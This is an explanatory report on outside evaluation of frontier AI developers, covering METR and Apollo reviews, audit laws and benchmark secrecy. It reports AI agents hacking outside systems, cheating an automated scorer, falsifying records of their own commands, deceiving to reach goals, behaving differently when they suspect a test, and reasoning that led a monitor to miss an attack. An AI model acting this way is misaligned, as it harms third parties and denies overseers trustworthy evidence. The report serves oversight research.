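Evaluators can also compete by keeping their questions secret, since developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. Another experiment with the Stanford simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, from October 2026, suggests that secrecy does not always make scores more meaningful. The experiment simulated 40 months of competition between six developers, with 13 benchmarks and a population of users. It compared all-public benchmarks with all-private ones, measuring the gap between a model's score and how well it served the users who cared about the abilities being tested.

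When language models made the strategic decisions, hiding the questions narrowed the gap on 10 benchmarks and widened it on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In the simulation, a hidden benchmark measures a slightly different mix of abilities from its public version. The clinical benchmark was mainly meant to measure knowledge, but its hidden version gave more weight to general reasoning. Developers had already improved general reasoning because other benchmarks rewarded it, so clinical scores rose without the models getting better at helping users with clinical questions.

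The researchers present these results as hypotheses to test, not as predictions about real markets. They chose the weights that set what each benchmark measures, and those weights largely determine where the gap widens. The simulation also has only one evaluator, so it can't show the effects of competition between evaluators.

It does suggest the hypothesis that a newcomer testing a neglected ability might also make other evaluators' scores more meaningful, because developers invest in what benchmarks reward. In simpler runs without language models, clinical and legal reasoning never got worse under secrecy if the original set of benchmarks included one for specialist knowledge. Researchers could check the hypothesis by following real models' scores before and after such a benchmark becomes popular.

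## Have outside evaluators changed what AI developers do?

Outside evaluators have led developers to correct their risk reports, look harder for security incidents and let the public see facts they had kept private. No developer is publicly known to have delayed or cancelled a release because of an evaluator's findings.

Outside evaluators' influence is hard to prove, because a developer that fixes a problem after an outside test may already have known about it. The evidence is strongest when a developer thought its work was finished but changed something after an outsider got involved.

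### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Apollo Research tested an early version for scheming. When deception helped the model reach a goal, it deceived people so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version to customers or internally. Anthropic published this advice in the system card that May.

Anthropic's own tests had found that early versions of the model obeyed harmful instructions in the system prompt too readily, and Anthropic thought this explained much of what Apollo had seen. It trained the model further and released a later version.

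Anthropic would therefore probably have fixed the problem without Apollo. But because of Apollo, customers learned that an outside organisation had considered an unfinished version unfit for use. The system card contained no formal assessment by Apollo of the finished model, so customers did not learn whether Apollo considered it fit.

### Corrections to Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are better evidence of influence, because METR published how its criticisms changed between drafts. METR raised 23 issues with an earlier draft of the 2025 sabotage report and 12 with the final one. Some of the 12 were new, so METR had dropped more than 11 of the original issues, either because Anthropic revised the report or because it answered METR's questions.

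METR also asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted information about how much its models differed in ability. Anthropic added a statement that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing behind Opus 4, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed. Readers still can't see the estimate itself.

Anthropic might have made some of these changes anyway, since it also had an internal team review the report. But Anthropic corrected its account of how training had affected the model's reasoning only after METR asked for details, so METR probably deserves credit for that correction.

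In March 2026, METR thought several claims in Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 were weak without more analysis. It also noted some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. Anthropic revised the report, but METR had agreed with the report's conclusion from the start, and the model was already on sale.

METR came closer to rejecting a conclusion in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it.

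METR agreed that the risk was very low because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

In a second review, METR assessed Anthropic's planned changes to the report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report still relies substantially on internal tests, monitoring and survey answers that the public can't see. METR had no reason to ask Anthropic to withdraw the model, since the two agreed about the risk. The review therefore doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if METR had concluded that the model was dangerous.

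### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, did discuss partial automation. Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR's criticism in May may have prompted the change, or Anthropic may have noticed a larger effect by then.

According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR spent 11 weeks between August and October studying the pace of AI development at Anthropic. It examined performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from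 AI.

The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Work without clear right answers may also have sped up less.

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but not much of the support for them. According to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was able to list which important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

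The public also learned how Anthropic's private report differed from the published one. According to Brinsa, the private report's central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The published wording, "Not yet by a factor of 2", was defensible, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

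A small difference like this can matter when a developer has set a warning threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The general trend was already public, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. But without METR, the public would probably not have learned that Anthropic's private estimate was close to two. The Associated Press covered the doubling the same day, in a story that Scripps News ran as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR published its findings only on 5 November, so it is too early to say whether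 they will change what Anthropic does.

METR had much less information for a review it published two weeks earlier. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers could judge the report's argument but not check the facts behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto this review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

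### The incident Anthropic had missed

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests and accidentally left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of what its models wrote and did.

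In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found some that its search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic told the affected organisations and made the incident public.

It then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. It found the same four incidents and no others that were similarly serious.

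Anthropic seems to have found the fourth incident because it was preparing for METR's analysis, which had not yet begun. It might have found the incident eventually, but it had already published the results of its search and had no obvious reason to search again. This is probably the best evidence that an outside evaluator has changed a developer's conduct as well as its reports.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it believed the targets were simulated. After a longer analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless. Nothing suggests that METR prompted this change. But an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks allows METR to examine all four incidents and other transcripts, and allows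 Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it.

### The inquiry at OpenAI

OpenAI invited in three researchers after the Hugging Face attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 700 of the 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board had taken part in the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how an automated scorer worked. Many of them had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat.

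Some agents also learned to falsify the record of their own commands. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained small falsifications. This is worrying for future investigations because transcripts are usually the main evidence of what an agent did.

The researchers' questions improved the evidence that OpenAI gave them. OpenAI had planned a visit of about two days. After the researchers questioned in their first private report how OpenAI had assembled the data, OpenAI invited them back. When their second report pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them again and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI also used their work in its own report on the incident.

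Much of the story would have come out without the outside researchers, though. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed the message board at a security conference on 5 August, three weeks before the researchers published. OpenAI's 37-page report also covered events before and after the attack that OpenAI had not asked the researchers to study. The researchers did not see that report in advance or check its claims.

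Wijk and colleagues took no fee, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders after a serious incident. That worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions.

A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* accused OpenAI of demanding very restrictive terms and then "taking full credit for having an independent investigation". The commenter wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The criticism of the terms seems fair, but the inquiry was more than publicity for OpenAI, because the researchers published uncomfortable details such as the falsified records.

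### Safety policies and release decisions

METR's widest influence may have come from developing the idea of "responsible scaling policies", which it promoted in September 2023. Under these policies, a developer decides in advance what safeguards to add as its models become more capable. By February 2025, METR could list safety policies from eight companies, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

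Developers had other reasons to write such policies, including government pressure, so some would probably have written them without METR. The policies also leave the final decision with the developer. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* describes developers' voluntary commitments as often vague and rarely a real constraint.

The closest thing to a delay came after the summer's incidents. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from scored attempts at tasks. Cotra presents this as a response to the incidents. Outside evaluators helped explain the incidents, but there is no evidence that they caused the slowdown.

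One reason developers haven't delayed releases is that evaluators have rarely given them grounds to. Each time METR reviewed all or part of an Anthropic risk report, it judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low. It also concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Apollo did advise Anthropic against deploying a model, but the version in question was unfinished and Anthropic could keep training it.

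There appears to be no public case of an evaluator advising against releasing a finished frontier model, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer would follow such advice. Evaluators often work under confidentiality agreements, so a private warning could have delayed a release without the public finding out.

### Outside testing since 2024

Outside evaluators had less opportunity to influence releases a few years ago. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, noted that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since then. At the time, the only recent example of pre-release access in public sources was Google DeepMind's work with AISI. Google DeepMind gave AISI only a safety-trained version of its model and did not let AISI train it further to look for hidden abilities.

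Developers replied that they used outside red teams. Stein-Perlman did not accept this as a substitute. In a typical red-teaming exercise, each expert spent about ten hours trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, whereas a specialist evaluator might spend 10,000 hours developing its tests.

This criticism is now mostly out of date. In 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before release. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual guardrails, as Stein-Perlman had recommended. METR has also interviewed staff, attacked developers' monitoring systems and read their internal risk reports.

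Some developers have been more open to outside evaluation than others. METR's list of updates for 2026 includes eight evaluations or reviews of individual developers' work up to early November, six concerning Anthropic and two concerning OpenAI. This count excludes the four-company Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face inquiry. Other developers may use different evaluators, but the public knows much less about what METR would find at those companies.

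In the comments on Stein-Perlman's post, a reader reported that someone at a developer had told them outside evaluators were slow and the company was far better at bringing out its models' abilities. This may be true of some capability tests, since a developer knows its model and can spend more on computing. But Anthropic miscounted its own survey and missed a security incident in its own search, so an outsider can be useful even if it is no better at running the model.

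Stein-Perlman also considered a stronger arrangement, in which a developer could not release a model until an outside evaluation found it safe, but doubted this would happen without regulation. None of METR's engagements in 2026 gave it the power to block a release.

### METR's view of its role

METR has warned people not to expect too much of it. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (2024), it said it had not meant to claim that it was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". It was open to becoming an auditor, depending on whether governments wanted to use third parties, whether developers gave it enough access, and whether it could hire people without weakening its research.

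METR's role is now more ambitious, but it still describes that role mainly as informing others. It says its mission is to "discover and publish evidence" about what AI systems can do, what risks they pose, and how well safeguards work. It also hopes to help provide early warnings and ways to check what developers are doing about risk.

METR still depends on others to impose consequences, but it does speak to people who can. In September, its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate about the Hugging Face incident and similar risks across the industry.

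Cotra, who worked on the OpenAI inquiry but writes in a personal capacity, doubts that checking developers' claims should come first. Those claims are often too vague to prove or disprove, and the science of how people might lose control of AI is still at an early stage. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so readers can reach their own conclusions.

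Publication can also influence developers that no evaluator has visited. Cotra often talks to researchers at AI companies who read rivals' risk reports and system cards to learn how those rivals train and monitor their models. Companies find it difficult to share such details privately with competitors. Published evidence also helps readers recognise when an evaluator is too friendly to the company it evaluates.

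The OpenAI inquiry came fairly close to this ideal, with detailed methods and many examples, though OpenAI allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The November assessment of Anthropic was much further from it. METR had excellent access, but readers have to trust its judgement about evidence they mostly can't see.

### Burden of proof and publicity

Some critics think outside evaluation does harm even when it is done well. Leading researchers have warned that AI could cause human extinction, so these critics want developers to prove their work is safe before continuing it. Tests can't certify that a model is safe. They argue that testing one model at a time lets developers carry on until somebody demonstrates a danger, which leaves the public to prove harm.

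Critics also argue that evaluators give developers free help and a reputation for openness, while drawing money and talented people away from campaigns for binding rules. The best evidence for this view is that no evaluator's finding is known to have stopped a release, and that developers still decide which evaluators get access.

METR's reviews of risk reports partly answer the first argument. Anthropic has to argue that risk is low, and METR judges whether the evidence is good enough, so the burden of proof is on the developer, at least formally. But when METR found the case inadequate in May, Anthropic only had to revise a document, and METR's own tests supplied some of the missing evidence. So the critics are right that a developer can fail to prove its case without having to stop anything.

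The argument about diverted effort is harder to settle, because nobody can know what the same money and people would have achieved in a campaign for stricter laws. But binding rules would need people who can test models and read developers' evidence, and today's evaluators are learning to do both. Painter's testimony also suggests that evaluation and lawmaking can support each other.

Leicht, who supports safety testing in principle, is more worried about publicity. A dramatic result makes a model sound impressive as well as dangerous, and developers can choose which results to feature in their system cards. If they release the models anyway, people get used to ignoring the warnings. When the models cause no disaster, opponents of regulation can argue that the evaluators were wrong to worry.

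METR's recent work doesn't fit this description very well. METR found that Anthropic miscounted its survey and that one employee could disable or fool some of the company's monitors, and both findings are poor advertising. But its finding that Anthropic's research had roughly doubled in speed could impress investors as easily as it could alarm regulators.

Leicht suggests that someone should turn test results into clear recommendations, from "don't release this at all" to release without limits. It should also be clear whether a result is about the current model or about where the technology is heading. METR drew this distinction in November, when it judged the immediate risk low but thought Anthropic might have passed a warning threshold. Evaluators rarely make release recommendations like Apollo's in 2025, although these would give outsiders the easiest way to see whether a developer had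 ignored its evaluators.

### Models that suspect a test

Anyone who evaluates a model's behaviour, including the developer's own staff, has to consider that the model may recognise the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can mention that it might be in a test and then behave exactly as it would have otherwise, so this does not mean that the model faked good behaviour 96% of the time. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this consistency "evaluation invariance" and distinguishes it from awareness of the test.

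Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 came closer to measuring an effect. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how strongly the model's awareness of being tested was connected to its choices. In 43% of transcripts, that awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

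To see why this effect matters, suppose a model takes a harmful action in one task out of 100 when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does (these numbers are invented). If it suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 trial runs, only the other 40 can reveal the problem, and the evaluator has about a two-thirds chance of seeing no harmful action. In 1,000 real tasks where the model suspected nothing, it would take about ten harmful actions.

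A model may also behave worse because it treats its environment as simulated. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation while it was on the real internet. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. An evaluator who saw the same behaviour in a sealed test might have dismissed it as part of the exercise.

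Anthropic tried to determine whether Mythos 5 really believed the internet wasn't real or was using that as an excuse. It reran the model from points in the original transcript with different evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

AISI had a similar incident with the same model in July. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated versions of the incident, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for other developers' models and advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

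METR had noticed part of this problem before the incidents became public. In its March review of the Opus 4.6 report, it warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment, and it recommended a deeper investigation. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misbehaviour as severe as it found in the incidents.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by editing transcripts, reading a model's internal state or studying its behavior in real use, but each method has gaps. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact and found it would have missed the PyPI attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

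## What do laws require of outside evaluators and auditors?

Developers could have refused almost every outside evaluation described so far, but lawmakers are starting to require them. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, which no other US state does. In the European Union, developers that sign a code of practice commit to having outsiders test their most advanced models. New York legislators have proposed audits similar to those in Illinois, and Virginia has ordered a study. Congress has not passed any such requirement.

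### The Illinois audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires audits only of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The operation count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay under the limit by splitting the training into stages. A start-up with little revenue doesn't need an audit, even if its model is very powerful.

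The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, not 1 January 2028 as Cooley states, but some duties, including the audit, don't begin until 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days to comply. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the public may not see the first reports until late 2028 or 2029.

Each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks the developer against this framework. Catastrophic risks are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The framework must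 cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of third parties, and risks from models the developer uses internally.

The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework and met the other duties in the same section of the Act, including the duty not to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor may therefore have to compare a developer's public statements with its private documents, as METR did with Anthropic's estimate of its research speed-up. The Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which probably covers wording like Anthropic's.

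The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety.

These rules prevent an auditor from owning the developer's shares or earning a bonus for a clean report, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could sell software to the developer or use its models for free.

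Illinois doesn't require auditors to be certified or to rotate between clients, both of which Gujarat required even before its experiment. Illinois also doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's work. It does require publication and a lead auditor's signature, so filing a false report may do more damage to an auditor's reputation.

The developer must give the auditor all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but an auditor without notes could struggle to defend a criticism that the developer disputes. The Act doesn't expressly entitle the auditor to run the model or interview staff. Records may show that a promised test took place, but are less likely to show whether the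 test was any good.

The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the requirements, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose the audit's methods and the auditors' conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of it. The developer can remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

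The developer makes these redactions after the auditor has finished. The next year's auditor could check them, since the audit covers the redaction rules and the auditor can see the unredacted report. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so the attorney general could presumably seek it in a lawsuit. The Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted reports from public-records requests, so it seems to have expected officials to obtain some of them.

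If an audit finds problems, the auditor may recommend improvements, but the developer doesn't have to make them or withdraw a model. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, skips the audit or misleads the public. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company covered.

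Developers may worry more about other consequences. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, although the Act itself gives private individuals no right to sue. Illinois at least lets its attorney general impose consequences, whereas no one can do so under METR's voluntary reviews. But the attorney general may have to decide whether to sue after reading only a redacted report.

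### Are there enough auditors?

Several technology trade groups, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the audit as premature, arguing that there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) calls the trade groups' argument weak, partly because the audit doesn't begin until 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that this leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

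The Act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the trade groups are right that frontier AI has few of either. The audit Illinois requires is still fairly manageable, because checking whether a company ran the tests it promised is much easier than certifying that its model is safe, and auditors in other industries already do similar work. NYU Stern suggests that the state's emergency management agency, which helps administer the Act, could publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

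### Auditing a developer against its own promises

Illinois mainly checks developers against their own frameworks, so a developer can make the audit easier by promising less. Josephine Schwab makes this objection to a similar New York law in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, arguing that penalising developers for breaking their frameworks rewards those that write undemanding ones.

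A careful developer that makes specific promises could get a worse audit report than a less careful one that makes vague promises. Suppose one developer promises that outside biologists will test every new model for four weeks, while another writes only that it "may also solicit external expert input", a phrase NYU Stern quotes as an example of the vague commitments in existing frameworks. If the first developer cuts a test to three weeks, the auditor may report a deviation and the attorney general could sue. The second can skip outside testing entirely without breaking this promise.

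Defenders of the audit can reply that it still shows when a developer has broken its own policy, which outsiders often can't tell otherwise. The Act also makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly, since a developer that makes a material change has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could weaken its framework before the Illinois duties begin, but readers could compare the versions because California's law has required published frameworks since January 2026.

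The objection is right about the incentive, but how strong that incentive is remains hard to predict. The fines are too small to give a rich company much reason to rewrite its safety policy. A public finding that it broke a promise might give it a stronger reason. The reply works only where a promise is specific enough to break, and covering the ten required subjects doesn't guarantee that. For example, a developer must describe its thresholds but can set them very high.

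Schwab proposes that assessors not only check compliance but also repeat the developer's capability tests, attack its safeguards, and judge whether its framework is adequate for the risks. Schwab concedes that judging adequacy is the hardest part because there is no authoritative standard, and wants regulators to write minimum criteria. METR's reviews of risk reports already come closer to this kind of assessment than the Illinois audit will be required to.

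### New York's proposed verifiers

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish and follow a framework but does not require an audit. According to NYU Stern, legislators passed an audit requirement, then dropped it after months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence.

The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), introduced in May, would add yearly checks by a "third party verifier". The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), introduced in July, has the same text. Both went to committee, and neither has become law.

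The verifier would check whether the developer had followed its framework, whether its redactions were justified, and whether its statements to the public and government were consistent with what the verifier found. It would also have to point out where the framework needs more clarity or detail. This requirement partly answers Schwab's objection, because a phrase like "may also solicit" would attract public criticism, though the developer wouldn't have to change it. The requirement would do less about a framework that is precise but weak, such as one that promises only one short test a year, because that promise is clear and very easy to audit.

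The bills also differ from the Illinois law in how results are disclosed. The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary, which would make it harder for the developer to present a bad report favourably. State officials could inspect the unredacted report on request. The public would get only the summary, whereas in Illinois it will also get a redacted copy of the full report.

Until 2029, developers could hire any verifier as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. After that, they would have to choose one the state had accredited for its expertise and handling of conflicts of interest. The state could also ban a verifier's staff from working for a frontier developer for some time after leaving. Such a ban would address the temptation of a job offer, as in Bak-Coleman's story about Andy.

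Even with accreditation, developers would still choose and pay their verifiers. Accreditation could keep out incompetent verifiers, but it might not stop developers from looking for the most lenient of the rest. New York's garages competed on leniency in emissions tests even though they were licensed.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's approach is to have outsiders test the model instead of auditing the developer's compliance. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious harm to public health or security. Developers can sign a voluntary code to show how they meet these duties. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits those who sign to having "independent external" evaluators test their models, in addition to doing their own testing.

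Under one of two exceptions, a developer doesn't need outside evaluators if it judges that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks are already acceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and there must be no other reason to expect materially greater risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might qualify, but a much more capable new model should not.

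The other exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. If it finds none, it can continue without one, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is a practical response to the shortage of evaluators, but it could also reward a developer for offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

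**Independence.** The Code defines independence more strictly than the Illinois rule does. An evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. A start-up that earned half its income from one developer, while owning no shares in it, might satisfy the Illinois rule but would probably fail the European one. The Code sets no percentage at which ordinary fees become dependence, so borderline cases are open to argument.

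Under the Code, developers should give evaluators enough time, computing and information to do the work properly. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. METR had half as long for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Developers also may not store or analyse an evaluator's test questions and the model's answers without permission, which makes it harder for them to train on the test. But phrases such as "adequate access" and "as appropriate" could let a developer offer much less than an evaluator wants.

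The developer reports the results to the European AI Office and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code sets no penalty for a bad test result, so any penalty would have to come under the AI Act. The public is entitled only to a summary of the developer's report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The provisions on outside evaluators don't give them a right to publish their findings.

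| | Illinois law | New York bills | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an assessment? | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers | Signatories whose models pose systemic risks |
| What does the outsider assess? | Compliance with the developer's framework and related duties | Compliance, clarity, redactions and public statements | The model's systemic risks |
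| Who chooses the outsider? | The developer | The developer, from accredited verifiers after 2028 | The developer |
| Who may pay? | The developer, if the fee doesn't depend on the result | The developer, on the same condition | The developer, if the evaluator doesn't depend on it financially |
| What access does the outsider get? | Necessary documents, without redactions | The same, with details set by the state | The model and technical information, usually for at least 20 business days |
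| What does the public see? | A summary and a redacted report | The verifier's summary | A summary of the developer's report, where necessary |
| What can follow a bad finding? | A lawsuit, with penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million | The same | The developer reconsiders whether the risk is acceptable |
| When does it start? | 1 January 2028 | Not yet law | Published in July 2025 |

### What Virginia enacted

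The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) orders a study of whether the state should develop a framework for independent verification organisations. It does not create or license any. Fathom (2026), which campaigns for these organisations, announced in April that the act had made Virginia the first state to "advance" them through legislation.

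The original bill would have let organisations apply to the state's information technology agency for a licence to assess AI models and applications, according to VPAP's *SB384* (2026), a legislative tracking page. The final law requires the commission to examine licensing only if it first recommends a framework.

The law passed by 84 votes to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other. Fathom cites these votes as a sign of growing consensus, but legislators who vote for a study may still oppose licensing. The study's topics include whether measurable indicators of risk exist, and a scheme of competing licensed verifiers would depend heavily on the answer. The commission's report was due by 1 November 2026, but there appears to be no public copy yet.

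### Federal proposals in December 2026

Congress has considered many AI bills without passing a general law on frontier models. As of September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would have required outside audits of advanced AI developers. A separate discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license verification organisations, which developers would hire.

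By December, attention had moved to stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would restrict releases the most, by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

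The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would have continuing access and would not rely on the developer for pay or future assignments, two of the main pressures on private evaluators. The government would have to recruit enough qualified people, and most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. The bill would also include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

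Anthropic's own draft bill would still let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and one that found an imminent risk of certain catastrophes would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. This would improve on confidential testing, because a developer could not keep such a finding from the government.

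Under Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Evaluators can rarely show that a disaster is imminent, so many serious warnings might not meet this test. Safety advocates complained that the bill would make dangerous models harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic agreed to change it.

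In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations demanded binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory, independent audits. One signatory, FAR.AI, does evaluation work and could gain business from such a law. Government standards would address the weak-framework objection because developers could no longer choose the standards they are audited against.

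A federal law could also replace the Illinois audit. Illinois will let developers follow designated federal rules instead of its own if those rules are equivalent or stricter, including on independent audits. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal rules would also violate Illinois law.

The White House has moved faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its "SI Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, a year before the Illinois requirement begins.

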